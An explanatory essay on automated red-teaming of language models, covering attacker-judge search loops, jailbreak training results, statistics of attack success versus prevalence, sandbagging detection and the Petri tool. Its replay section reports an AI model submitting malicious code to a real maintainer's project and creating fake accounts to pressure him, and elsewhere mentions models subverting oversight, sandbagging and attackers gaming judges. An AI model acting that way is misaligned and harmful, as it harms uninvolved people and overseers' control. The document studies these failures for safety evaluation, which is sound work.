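# Automated red-teaming: a form of oversight, or only a way to elicit failures?

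## How automated red-teaming works, and the question it raises

Automated red-teaming uses AI models or algorithms to search for inputs that make an AI system misbehave. The name comes from military and computer-security exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. People can do the same work by hand, and the main advantage of automation is that it can test many more inputs. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) counts both as red teaming, which it describes as a structured exploration of the risks a new system may pose.

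The misbehaviour may be an insult, a leaked phone number or instructions for a crime. If the system can act as well as talk, it may also be an unauthorised action. Developers use the failures they find to repair the model. They also cite the results as evidence that the model is safe. This second use is contested because searching for failures is not obviously the same as checking how a system behaves.

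### The search loop

The system under test is the *target*. An *attacker*, which is a model or an algorithm, proposes inputs to it, and a *judge* (a person, a model or a fixed rule) decides whether each output is a failure. One round goes like this:

1. The attacker writes an input, such as a question, or an email that the target will read in the course of its work.
2. The target responds. If it is an agent, meaning a model that can use tools, the response includes whatever it does with them.
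3. The judge scores the response, either as a yes or no or as a probability that it is a failure.
4. The score goes back to the attacker and shapes the next attempt.

Step 4 turns a test into a search. An attacker that sees the score can try variations on an attempt that almost worked, which isn't possible with a fixed list of questions.

The same step makes the judge a weak point, since the attacker gets better at whatever the judge rewards. Agents are especially hard to judge because their reports can differ from what they did. *GreyZone* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent applications, therefore requires evidence of what happened. An agent's statement that it disclosed private information does not establish a leak unless the information reached someone with no right to it. A timeout does not show that the agent resisted the attack, since the attack may never have reached it.

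### What the attacker optimises

The simplest attacker is a language model prompted to write test questions, with no optimisation. The developer samples many questions and keeps those on which the target fails. The questions are varied and natural, but most of them cause no failure.

Reinforcement learning updates the attacker itself to raise the average of *r*(*x*, *y*), the judge's score for the attacker's input *x* and the target's output *y*. The attacker's success rate rises, but this objective doesn't reward finding a new kind of failure more than repeating a known one.

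Other methods make variety part of the objective. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), in a short history of the field, mentions attackers rewarded for novel test cases and Bayesian optimisation, a statistical technique that uses the results so far to choose which candidates to try next.

Multi-turn attackers work over a whole conversation or task. They read each reply before writing the next message, so an opening that achieves nothing by itself can still help a later message succeed. Anthropic's *Petri*, an open-source tool that works this way, sends AI agents to test a target across many scenarios. Anthropic ran it on 14 models from 111 seed instructions and elicited behaviors including deception and cooperation with human misuse. Attackers also no longer have to draw their goals from a fixed list of harms. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker that takes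 a goal in ordinary language and a second model that judges whether the attack achieved it. The evaluation includes goals absent from training.

### The first large experiment

The method in its present form dates from February 2022, some months before ChatGPT. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write questions for another, a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. The results are too old to show how safe any current model is, but the experiment shows unusually clearly how the loop works.

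Gopher also served as the attacker, under a different prompt. The judge was a smaller version of Gopher, with 1.4 billion parameters, which the team had trained to recognise offensive replies in a dialogue. Without training the attacker for the task, the team sampled half a million questions from it. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%. The judge rated only about 2.3% of the questions as offensive in themselves.

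The team then tried to raise the rate. One method put earlier questions into the attacker's prompt as examples, choosing each with a probability proportional to *e*^(*r*/*T*), where *r* is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive and *T* is 0.1. A question that scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one that scored 0.1. Another method trained the attacker on the questions that had drawn offensive replies.

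Reinforcement learning drew offensive replies most often. The team added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because otherwise the attacker tends to repeat a single successful attack. With the weakest penalty they tried, the chatbot replied offensively more than 40% of the time, and 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Training had reinforced questions about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, which tended to draw offensive replies. With a somewhat stronger penalty, the attacker's questions were about as difficult and varied as those that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset.

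The 40% and the 3.7% describe the same chatbot under different attackers, so the higher figure is not worse news about the chatbot. The less successful attacker may well be more useful to someone who wants to repair the chatbot, since the 18,444 failures that attacker found fell into groups with different causes. The chatbot went along with questions that had an unethical premise, and it gave crude answers to questions about embarrassing moments. One offensive joke occurred 546 times in the training text, which suggests an obvious repair. Of the 100 phrases most closely tied to offensive replies, 37 did not appear in the human-written dataset.

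Perez and colleagues also looked for other harms. The chatbot repeated at least 13 consecutive words of its training data in 1,709 replies. When the attacker asked for phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained one, and some of the numbers belonged to real people. In dialogues of up to 16 turns, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the dialogue went on.

The researchers offered the method as a complement to manual testing and did not promise that it would find every failure, because a biased attacker model tests some subjects too little and a flawed judge misses some failures.

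### Success against variety

Two years later, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) addressed the "invisible" problem by splitting the job in two. A language model first generates a long, varied list of goals, each with a yes-or-no criterion for success. An attacker then learns to reach whichever goal it is given. It makes several attempts in a row at the same goal and receives a lower reward when a new attempt resembles an earlier one in style.

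The attacker's reward is success multiplied by a term for length and, depending on the attempt, by a term for staying near a supplied example or for differing from earlier attempts. Because the reward is a product, an attacker that does badly on one term cannot make up for it by doing well on another.

The attackers were models about the size of GPT-3.5, and the target was GPT-4 Turbo. In one experiment the attackers tried to produce jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give answers its safety rules forbid. Each attacker had ten attempts at every goal in a held-out test set. Higher diversity figures mean the attacks differed more from one another.

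| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity of attacks | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning, after Perez and colleagues | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Multi-step reinforcement learning with a style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

So the trade-off is weaker but still exists. The results also vary a good deal between training runs, with an error of plus or minus 42 percentage points on the 69% figure.

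In the table, "success" means that OpenAI's general moderation model flagged the response. When Beutel and colleagues instead checked whether the response met the specific goal, the multi-step attackers succeeded 3% of the time and the plain one never did. The attackers had mostly learned to trigger the moderation model rather than follow their instructions. The flagged responses may still have been bad, but changing only what the judge checked for lowered the reported success rate from 79% to 3%. The team also warns that an attacker can score by exploiting a weakness in the grader instead of finding one in the target.

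By 2026, automated attackers were outperforming people at some red-teaming tasks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that its automated attacker succeeded in 84% of a set of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an automated system met the company's goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties (open contests with rewards) combined.

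### Two rates that are easy to confuse

All of these experiments are forms of *elicitation*, which means getting a system to show a behaviour or ability that it has but may not show by default. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of an attacker's attempts that the judge counts as making the system fail.

Published figures do not always follow that definition. For one experiment, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of test cases on which at least one attack worked, while OpenAI's announcement of the same system gives an average over attempts. The choice can matter a lot. In the 2024 jailbreak experiment, the multi-step attackers succeeded on roughly 80 to 85% of attempts, but on 100% of goals if only the best of the ten attempts counts.

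*Prevalence* is how often a failure occurs over the inputs a system receives in real use, which come from users rather than the attacker. Neither the 3.7% nor the 40% from 2022 is a prevalence, and prevalence can't be calculated from those two numbers alone. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, goes further, arguing that a harm rate is not a property of a model at all. The observed rate depends on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling method, and changing any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the same.

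### The refund assistant

In a hypothetical example, a shop runs an AI assistant that answers customers and can issue refunds within a written policy. In 1 of every 100,000 ordinary requests, from customers who aren't trying to trick it, the assistant issues a refund that the policy doesn't authorise. If the shop handles two million requests a year, the assistant issues about twenty unauthorised refunds, perhaps without anyone noticing.

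Real agents have failed in similar ways under deliberate attack. OpenAI describes how GPT-Red got a live vending-machine agent to cut a price to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. The refund fault is less obvious, and the shop might ask a red team to do any of three things about it.

The aim might be to find the fault, in which case one request that reliably produces an unauthorised refund, with the payment record to prove it, would be enough. A good attacker might find a wording that works four times in ten even though the fault affects only 1 in 100,000 ordinary customers. Every attack can also fail while the refunds keep going out, if the fault depends on something the attacker never tries, such as an order paid partly with a gift card.

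A company might want to measure how often a fault occurs, which takes requests that resemble what customers send, in their usual proportions. An automated attacker is a very poor source of such requests because it looks for the ones that cause failures. Researchers have sometimes combined finding failures with measuring them. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) set out to discover, measure and reduce harmful outputs. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes separate agents for the two tasks. One probes a model for concerning behaviour in hundreds of parallel conversations, and another builds tests of how often a given behaviour occurs.

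The shop might instead want the assistant supervised, so that someone or something notices a bad refund just before or after it goes out and can stop or reverse it. Finding the fault in March does not stop or reverse a bad refund in June, though it may help a supervisor know what to look for.

Automated red-teaming can clearly do the first of these jobs, but it is much less clear whether it can do the other two. The supervising job raises the hard question of whether the search is a form of oversight, which means observing and judging what a system does and having the power to correct it, or only a way to elicit failures. There is a case for calling it oversight, because the loop contains an observer and a judge, and a developer who retrains the model on its failures is correcting it. But the loop observes only how the target reacts to inputs the attacker chose, often before release. It does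 not observe how the model responds to later requests from real customers, such as the one with the gift card.

The answer determines what a developer may claim. A developer needs different evidence to show that it found and repaired a fault, that the fault occurs less than once in 100,000 requests, and that it would catch the fault if it occurred. According to Kaur, every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before deploying a model, and regulators have begun to treat these evaluations as the main empirical basis for their decisions.

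Even careful researchers can move from describing what a search found to making a broader claim about the model. In 2022, Perez and colleagues also had their attacker ask the chatbot for home addresses. They got a single address, apparently made up, and concluded that the chatbot was at low risk of giving out valid ones. That conclusion seems fair for the questions their attacker had written. Elsewhere in the paper they are stricter, and say that a search without failures is evidence about "the distribution of tested cases", which doesn't include users who ask in some other way.

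## What a discovered failure proves

If a red team finds a message that makes the shop's refund assistant pay out against the policy, it has proved that such a message exists. Checking the proof requires the message, the assistant's version and settings, and the payment record. The checker doesn't need to know whether the message came from a trained attacker, an employee, or a program that strings words together at random. Similarly, anyone can check a claimed factor of a large number by dividing, without knowing how it was found.

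A discovered failure proves that at least one input in the tested set makes the target fail. It therefore refutes any claim that the target never fails on that set, no matter how many other tests the target has passed.

Language models complicate this a little because they usually generate text partly at random. The same message may cause a bad refund on one run and a correct answer on the next. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that the target fails on message *x*, one observed failure proves that *p*(*x*) is above zero but gives little other information about its size. Rerunning the message guards against mistakes in the record and gives a rough estimate of *p*(*x*). If the record is sound, though, the bad refund did happen, even if fifty reruns don't reproduce it.

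The logic is hard to dispute. Most disagreements about red-teaming results are about whether the output was really a failure (*F*) and whether the input is one that anybody should care about (*X*).

### When the judge is wrong

A person can read a handful of findings, but an automated search may produce thousands. If real failures are rare, most of the outputs that even a fairly accurate judge flags will be false alarms. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 89% accuracy for its automated failure detector. Suppose a detector is right 89% of the time on both failures and harmless outputs, and that 10 outputs in 1,000 are real failures. It will flag about 9 of the 10 failures and about 109 of the 990 harmless outputs, so only about 8% of its flags will be correct.

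A second judge of the same accuracy would raise that to about 40%, but only if the two judges' errors were independent. A judge that mistakes fictional threats for real ones will probably do so again, and rerunning the target only produces more fictional threats for it to misclassify.

Wei and colleagues report 47 validated vulnerabilities in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, and their procedure checks whether findings reproduce. Their categories include deceptive alignment (roughly, when a model pretends to share its developers' goals) and *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance). Whether a response fits either category depends on why the model gave it. Reproducing the response shows that the model gives it reliably, but does not show that it was deceptive.

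Optimisation makes judge error worse because the attacker can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Beutel and colleagues trained attackers that learned to trigger the moderation model in much the same way.

People can also draw a stronger conclusion than a judge's criterion supports, even when the judge applies it correctly. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) criticize red-teaming exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, without testing whether anyone could use it. They propose measuring *U*, the performance of people with the AI model divided by that of people with only conventional tools such as web search. If *U* is 1, the model adds nothing. If people can do the task only with the model, *U* is infinite, which the researchers treat as a flag for the highest scrutiny.

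A forbidden chemistry answer copied from a textbook might have a *U* close to 1. It would still refute the claim that the model never gives such answers, but it would be poor evidence that the model makes chemical weapons easier to build, which is usually the concern. When the refund assistant fails, the failure almost always shows harm as well, because the money has left the account.

### Behaviour that the test creates

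The attacker often writes the whole scene as well as the question. If it asks the target to play a con artist, the target's lies are unsurprising. Telling the target to reach a goal whatever the consequences may produce recklessness it would not otherwise show. And if the scene is crude enough, the target may just be continuing a familiar story.

Petri, Anthropic's testing tool, gives the attacker a great deal of control over the situation the target model faces. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a plain-language description of what to investigate. An AI model called the auditor then plays the users and makes up whatever else the situation requires. According to Anthropic, the auditor can change the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), invent tools, and roll a conversation back to try another direction. A second model judges the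 transcripts. Testing a new hypothesis takes a researcher only minutes of hands-on work, and Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

When Anthropic first ran Petri, the behaviours it elicited included attempts to subvert oversight and to report an employer's wrongdoing. Models sometimes tried to blow the whistle even when the scenario made clear that the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following a familiar narrative more than acting on a coherent wish to prevent harm.

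These transcripts prove that some models will report their employer to outsiders without being asked, at least in a Petri scenario. They are weak evidence that the models weigh harms and act on the result. A developer who wanted to stop the reports would need to know whether the models are weighing harms or following a story, because better information about the harm might not help if they are following a story.

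Anthropic presents Petri as a way to explore hypotheses. It cautions that the results depend on what the test scenarios cover and how capable the auditor models are, and that a scenario may reveal to the target model that it is being tested.

Every output depends on the input in some way, so asking whether a test revealed a behaviour or created it is less useful than asking which features of the input the behaviour depends on, and whether those features occur in real use. A researcher can check whether a feature matters by changing it, keeping the rest of the input the same and running the test again. If a target lies when given the role of a con artist and stops when the role is removed, the original test mostly found that the target plays roles on request. If an assistant issues a bad refund after a leading sentence, and still issues it when that sentence is removed, the sentence was not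 the cause.

### Replaying a failure

The most detailed recent example of this approach began with an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. It had internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

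In the worst case, the AI system submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Nobody had been searching for this failure. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

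The failure certainly occurred, and against a real target, but its cause was unclear. During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", so it may have wrongly concluded that the maintainer was a character in the exercise. If that mistake caused the attack, correcting it should stop the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the incident. An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its history and continues from the summary. The researchers created such a summary for the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona", then added as many as 16 clarifications, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. Mythos 5 then resumed the task for up to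 50 turns, while a version of Petri with no internet access simulated the results of the model's actions.

The researchers also gave Mythos 5 the same edited summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise, which let them compare its answers with its behavior given the same information.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it attacked no less often. With all 16 clarifications, it went on to prepare or carry out an attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it did so in 3 of 25.

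This is strong evidence that an innocent mistake isn't the whole explanation, since the model kept attacking even though, when asked, it could work out from the same information that the attack was wrong. It also shows that an explicit prohibition mattered far more than any number of facts about the maintainer. The researchers still find the three remaining attacks concerning, although they note that such a prohibition would appear more often in a system or user prompt than in a summary.

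They think Mythos 5 was engaging in a form of "motivated reasoning", that is, reasoning biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task. As evidence, they listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. One took a configuration file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers have such a file. Another treated dates in 2026 as proof of a simulation, although the year was 2026. Every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also gave such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain them.

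Another possible explanation is that an agent might carry on with whatever plan it finds in its notes. The clarifications changed what the summary said about the maintainer, but the summary still contained a half-finished attack. This may explain some of the behavior but probably not all of it, because Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 new simulated scenarios that began with a summary of failed attempts at the assigned challenge. Mythos 5 still tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs.

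The case for motivated reasoning is weaker than the case against an innocent mistake. It relies on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which the researchers had no clear way to verify. The results also depended on how the questions were worded. In one comparison, six of the seven models often attacked in circumstances where they said a real person would be harmed, but when the question was whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions. The replays were also simulations, so a model that called the maintainer simulated was right, even if the summary gave it no good grounds for thinking so.

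It is also unclear what in training might have produced the bias. Anthropic investigated this after separate incidents, one involving Mythos 5, and could not identify a single root cause.

### Ability and tendency

A discovered failure proves that a system has the *ability* to fail that way under some conditions. It may be only weak evidence of a *tendency* to do so under ordinary ones, especially if the attacker had to work hard to cause the failure.

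For some purposes, the model's ability is what matters. A developer who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack should push it as hard as possible, since anyone who steals the model will do the same. But it is difficult to know whether the developer has pushed hard enough.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) devised an early test of this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained language models to use certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Because the password restored these abilities, the researchers knew the models had them and could check whether an elicitation method recovered them without it.

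Further training on a few high-quality demonstrations of the task was often enough to recover the full ability. Training on one hidden ability could also unlock others, including some behind a different password. Reinforcement learning often worked even without demonstrations, as long as the researchers could score the model's attempts. Further training was less reliable without good demonstrations, which is a serious limitation because people may be unable to demonstrate a task that a model does better than they do. A model that came to hide an ability in some other way might also be harder to unlock than one that researchers had locked on purpose.

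Training can also teach a model something new, so a better score afterwards doesn't prove that the model was hiding anything. A few demonstrations are unlikely to teach a difficult skill from scratch, but they can teach the format of a task or correct a bad habit. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes a later exercise that compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging. A single correct demonstration was enough to bring out the hidden abilities, but training sometimes also improved models that had hidden nothing.

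Even a perfect elicitation method would not measure how a model tends to behave. A password-locked model, for example, may never show its hidden ability to an ordinary user, who doesn't know the password and can't retrain the model.

Researchers studying a model's tendencies have to let it choose how to act. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four leading models would sabotage AI safety research while working as coding assistants. It found no confirmed cases of sabotage, although any of the four could presumably have written code with a deliberate bug. Some models frequently refused to do the work.

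The rate at which a model misbehaves can reflect both its ability to misbehave and its tendency to do so. In 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The models included Anthropic's Opus and Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT models. When a model held back, they also looked at the reasons it gave in its written reasoning.

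| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

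GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly didn't attack because it met or expected practical difficulties. It might well attack more often if attacking were easier or it were more capable. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, which is more reassuring, although the newer Anthropic models also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low because in 153 of its 200 runs the model filled its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, before the test ended.

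### What an artificial failure still refutes

Developers sometimes dismiss a finding because the scenario was contrived. Whether that is a good reason depends on what they had claimed. If the shop had claimed that no customer message could produce an unauthorised refund, then a page of gibberish that produces one refutes the claim, provided that a customer could send it. This is true even if no ordinary customer would send it, because the claim also covered dishonest customers, who have good reason to look for such a message.

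The reply is much stronger if the attacker needed powers that no customer has. For example, Petri's auditor can rewrite the target's system prompt, which the shop's customers cannot do. A failure that depends on a rewritten system prompt lies outside *X*, the set the shop's claim covers. It would still refute a broader claim by the model's developer that the model never behaves this way in any setting.

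A contrived message that triggers a bad refund hardly affects the claim that bad refunds are rare, since that claim already allows for some failures and the message shows almost nothing about how many there are.

A threat that a model writes for a character in a role-play refutes the claim "the model never writes threats" unless the claim makes an exception for fiction. The developer can reasonably add that exception, and the new claim will probably be clearer and easier to test. But a developer who adds an exception after every finding can end up with a claim that covers only the kinds of input nobody has tested yet.

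The hardest cases are when the target says it is in a simulation and then misbehaves. The developer can argue the model would have acted differently if the people had been real. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat the misbehaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure. Mythos 5 had said that a real person was simulated while attacking that person's project. They also cite OpenAI's finding of awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of its own internal traffic, where the work was real. If models make this mistake in real use, good behaviour that depends on their recognising real situations is not very reliable.

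GPT-6 Astra is a borderline case. In 89% of runs in the simulated scenarios, it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its attacks still exceeded the scope of its instructions, so they refute the claim that it always stays within scope during an exercise. It is much less clear how often it would attack on a real network, where it may behave quite differently.

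## How often a failure occurs

Suppose the refund assistant fails only on orders that the customer has partly returned and then reports as lost. One ordinary request in 40,000 concerns such an order, and the assistant gets 40% of these wrong. It therefore fails on 0.4 × 1/40,000 of ordinary requests, which is 1 in 100,000, or 0.001%. An attacker that has found this weakness sends only requests of this kind and succeeds in 40% of its attempts.

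At a second shop with the same assistant, 1 request in 40 concerns such an order. The attacker still succeeds 40% of the time, but 1% of ordinary requests end in a bad refund, a thousand times the rate at the first shop. The attack success rate doesn't measure how often customers send the kind of request the attacker targets.

### Reweighting the attacker's results

As before, let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the assistant fails on message *x*. Let *u*(*x*) be the share of users' requests that consist of *x*, and *a*(*x*) the share of the attacker's attempts that do. Then

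prevalence = Σ *u*(*x*) *p*(*x*)

attack success rate = Σ *a*(*x*) *p*(*x*)

Both are averages of *p*(*x*), with different weights. Multiplying and dividing the first by *a*(*x*) connects them:

prevalence = Σ *a*(*x*) · [*u*(*x*)/*a*(*x*)] · *p*(*x*)

This is an average over the attacker's attempts in which each failure counts as *u*(*x*)/*a*(*x*) instead of 1, a technique called *importance sampling*. If the attacker's requests resemble those that customers send about partly returned orders, each one is 40,000 times as common among the attacker's attempts as among ordinary requests, so each failure counts as 1/40,000. From 400 failures in 1,000 attempts, the shop would estimate a failure rate of 0.4/40,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is correct. It would need about 67 million ordinary requests to measure the rate as precisely by simple counting.

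So a skilled attacker could in principle make measurement take much less computation. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that any red-teaming method can become an estimator in this way if someone can compute the ratios. In practice that is often impossible, because of problems with both the numerator and the denominator.

Before release there are no customers, so *u*(*x*) is a guess. Afterwards the shop has a log, but nearly every message in it is unique, so the shop can't tell from it how probable any particular message was. The shop could train a language model on the log and use that model's probabilities, but they would be only as good as the model's imitation of customers. A language model used as the attacker also assigns a computable probability to each message it writes. But once the attacker reads replies, discards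 near-duplicates and submits only its best attempts, the probability that it submits a given message is very hard to calculate.

The attacker also has to try every kind of input that can cause a failure. If the assistant has another fault affecting gift-card orders and the attacker never sends one, those failures drop out of the sum, and the estimate is too low without any warning. Trying such inputs very rarely is almost as bad, because the weights on the resulting failures can become extremely large, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes. The estimate then varies widely from one run to the next, or collapses, even though the search finds more failures than ordinary sampling would.

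### Comparing success rates

A developer who can't measure prevalence may still want to say that a new model is safer than the old one because attacks on it succeed less often. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat a measured success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates the rate for a wider population of patients. They consider a comparison meaningful if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*) and the measured rates estimate them accurately (*measurement validity*). To define the underlying probability, a study has to state what counts as success, what range of attack goals it is about and what the attacker may do.

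A published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the method that scored 89%, the experimenters sampled 392 responses to each harmful request, eight under each of 49 model settings. A scoring model then picked the most promising response for the judge. For the other method, they generated one response per request. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The two percentages therefore measure different things, and the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

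Chouldechova and colleagues also tested plain harmful requests without a jailbreak. They sent each request 50 times to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, with the randomness of its answers turned up, and counted the request as a success if any of the 50 responses was harmful. The success rate was 83%. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88%, although that study used a different judge.

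Measurement validity often fails because of the judge. If the judge catches a share *TPR* of the real failures and wrongly flags a share *FPR* of the harmless outputs, and the true rate is *α*, the measured rate will on average be

*TPR* · *α* + *FPR* · (1 − *α*)

In the researchers' illustration, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. Yet the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems. When failures are rare, false alarms also make up most of the measured rate. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the judge wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs, the measured rate will be about a hundred times too high.

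A comparison of two versions of the assistant can be fair if both face the same attacker, goals and number of attempts, and their results are judged with equal accuracy. But the version that does better against the attacker could still do worse with customers.

### The rule of three

The direct way to measure prevalence is to draw requests at random from real use, run the assistant on them and count the failures. For a rare failure, the count will often be zero, which doesn't mean the rate is zero.

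Suppose the true failure rate is *r* and the shop tests *n* independent requests. Each one passes with probability 1 − *r*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. By the usual convention, the shop can rule out any *r* that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate it can't rule out is the solution of

(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *r*, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so

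*r* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the *rule of three*. Kaur credits the zero-failure bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and calculates that a tester needs 299 prompts without a failure to bound the harm rate at 1%. To bound it at 1 in 100,000, the shop needs about 300,000 requests without a failure. The safety benchmark AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a perfect score on a test of that size gives a bound of about 0.6% at best. In a shop with two million requests a year, that bound would allow up to about 11,500 bad refunds.

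The bound holds "at 95% confidence", meaning that if the true failure rate were above it, a run this long with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty. This is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound.

A shop that plans for exactly 300,000 requests also risks having too few. If the assistant fails once in 100,000 requests, the shop should expect three failures. Even an assistant that fails a tenth as often will fail at least once in about a quarter of such tests. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the shop would then need some 474,000 requests to make the same claim.

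The derivation assumes independent requests, and test prompts often aren't independent. Suppose the shop has only 3,000 real requests and gets a language model to write 100 versions of each. If the assistant always treats the versions of a request alike, the 300,000 prompts amount to 3,000 trials, and the bound is 1 in 1,000. For cases in between, survey statisticians use the approximation

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

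where *m* is the number of prompts in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With *m* = 100 and *ρ* = 0.1, the 300,000 prompts are worth about 27,500 and the bound is roughly 1 in 9,000. A fairly weak correlation has wiped out nine-tenths of the sample. Worse, a clean run gives the shop no way to estimate *ρ*, since all the outcomes are the same. It would have to borrow a value from some other test in which failures did occur.

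Running one request 300,000 times is the extreme case, and it bounds the failure rate for that request only. The rule doesn't apply to an attacker that chooses each attempt based on the last, so judging the value of a failed adaptive search requires a separate argument.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Testing 300,000 requests may be affordable, but testing hundreds of millions usually isn't, and some failures would be serious even at a rate of 1 in 100 million requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from a small test by recording more about each query than whether it failed.

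Jones and colleagues measure each query's *elicitation probability*, *p*(*x*), which is the chance that a randomly sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that causes no failure in the test may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and some queries have much higher probabilities than others. They look at how the highest probability grows as the number of queries grows.

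To do this they convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises, at least near the top. The team fits the line to the ten highest scores and extends it. If the line holds, −ln *p* for the worst query shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries goes up tenfold. With made-up numbers, a forecast from the first two rows would look like this:

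| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one | −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 100,000 | 11.5 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 15,000 | 9.6 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 3,000 | 8.0 |

The same line forecasts the chance of at least one failure when every query gets a single response, 1 − Π(1 − *p*ᵢ). That chance can be high even if no single query is very likely to fail.

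The behaviour in the main experiments was giving out information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the team used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten.

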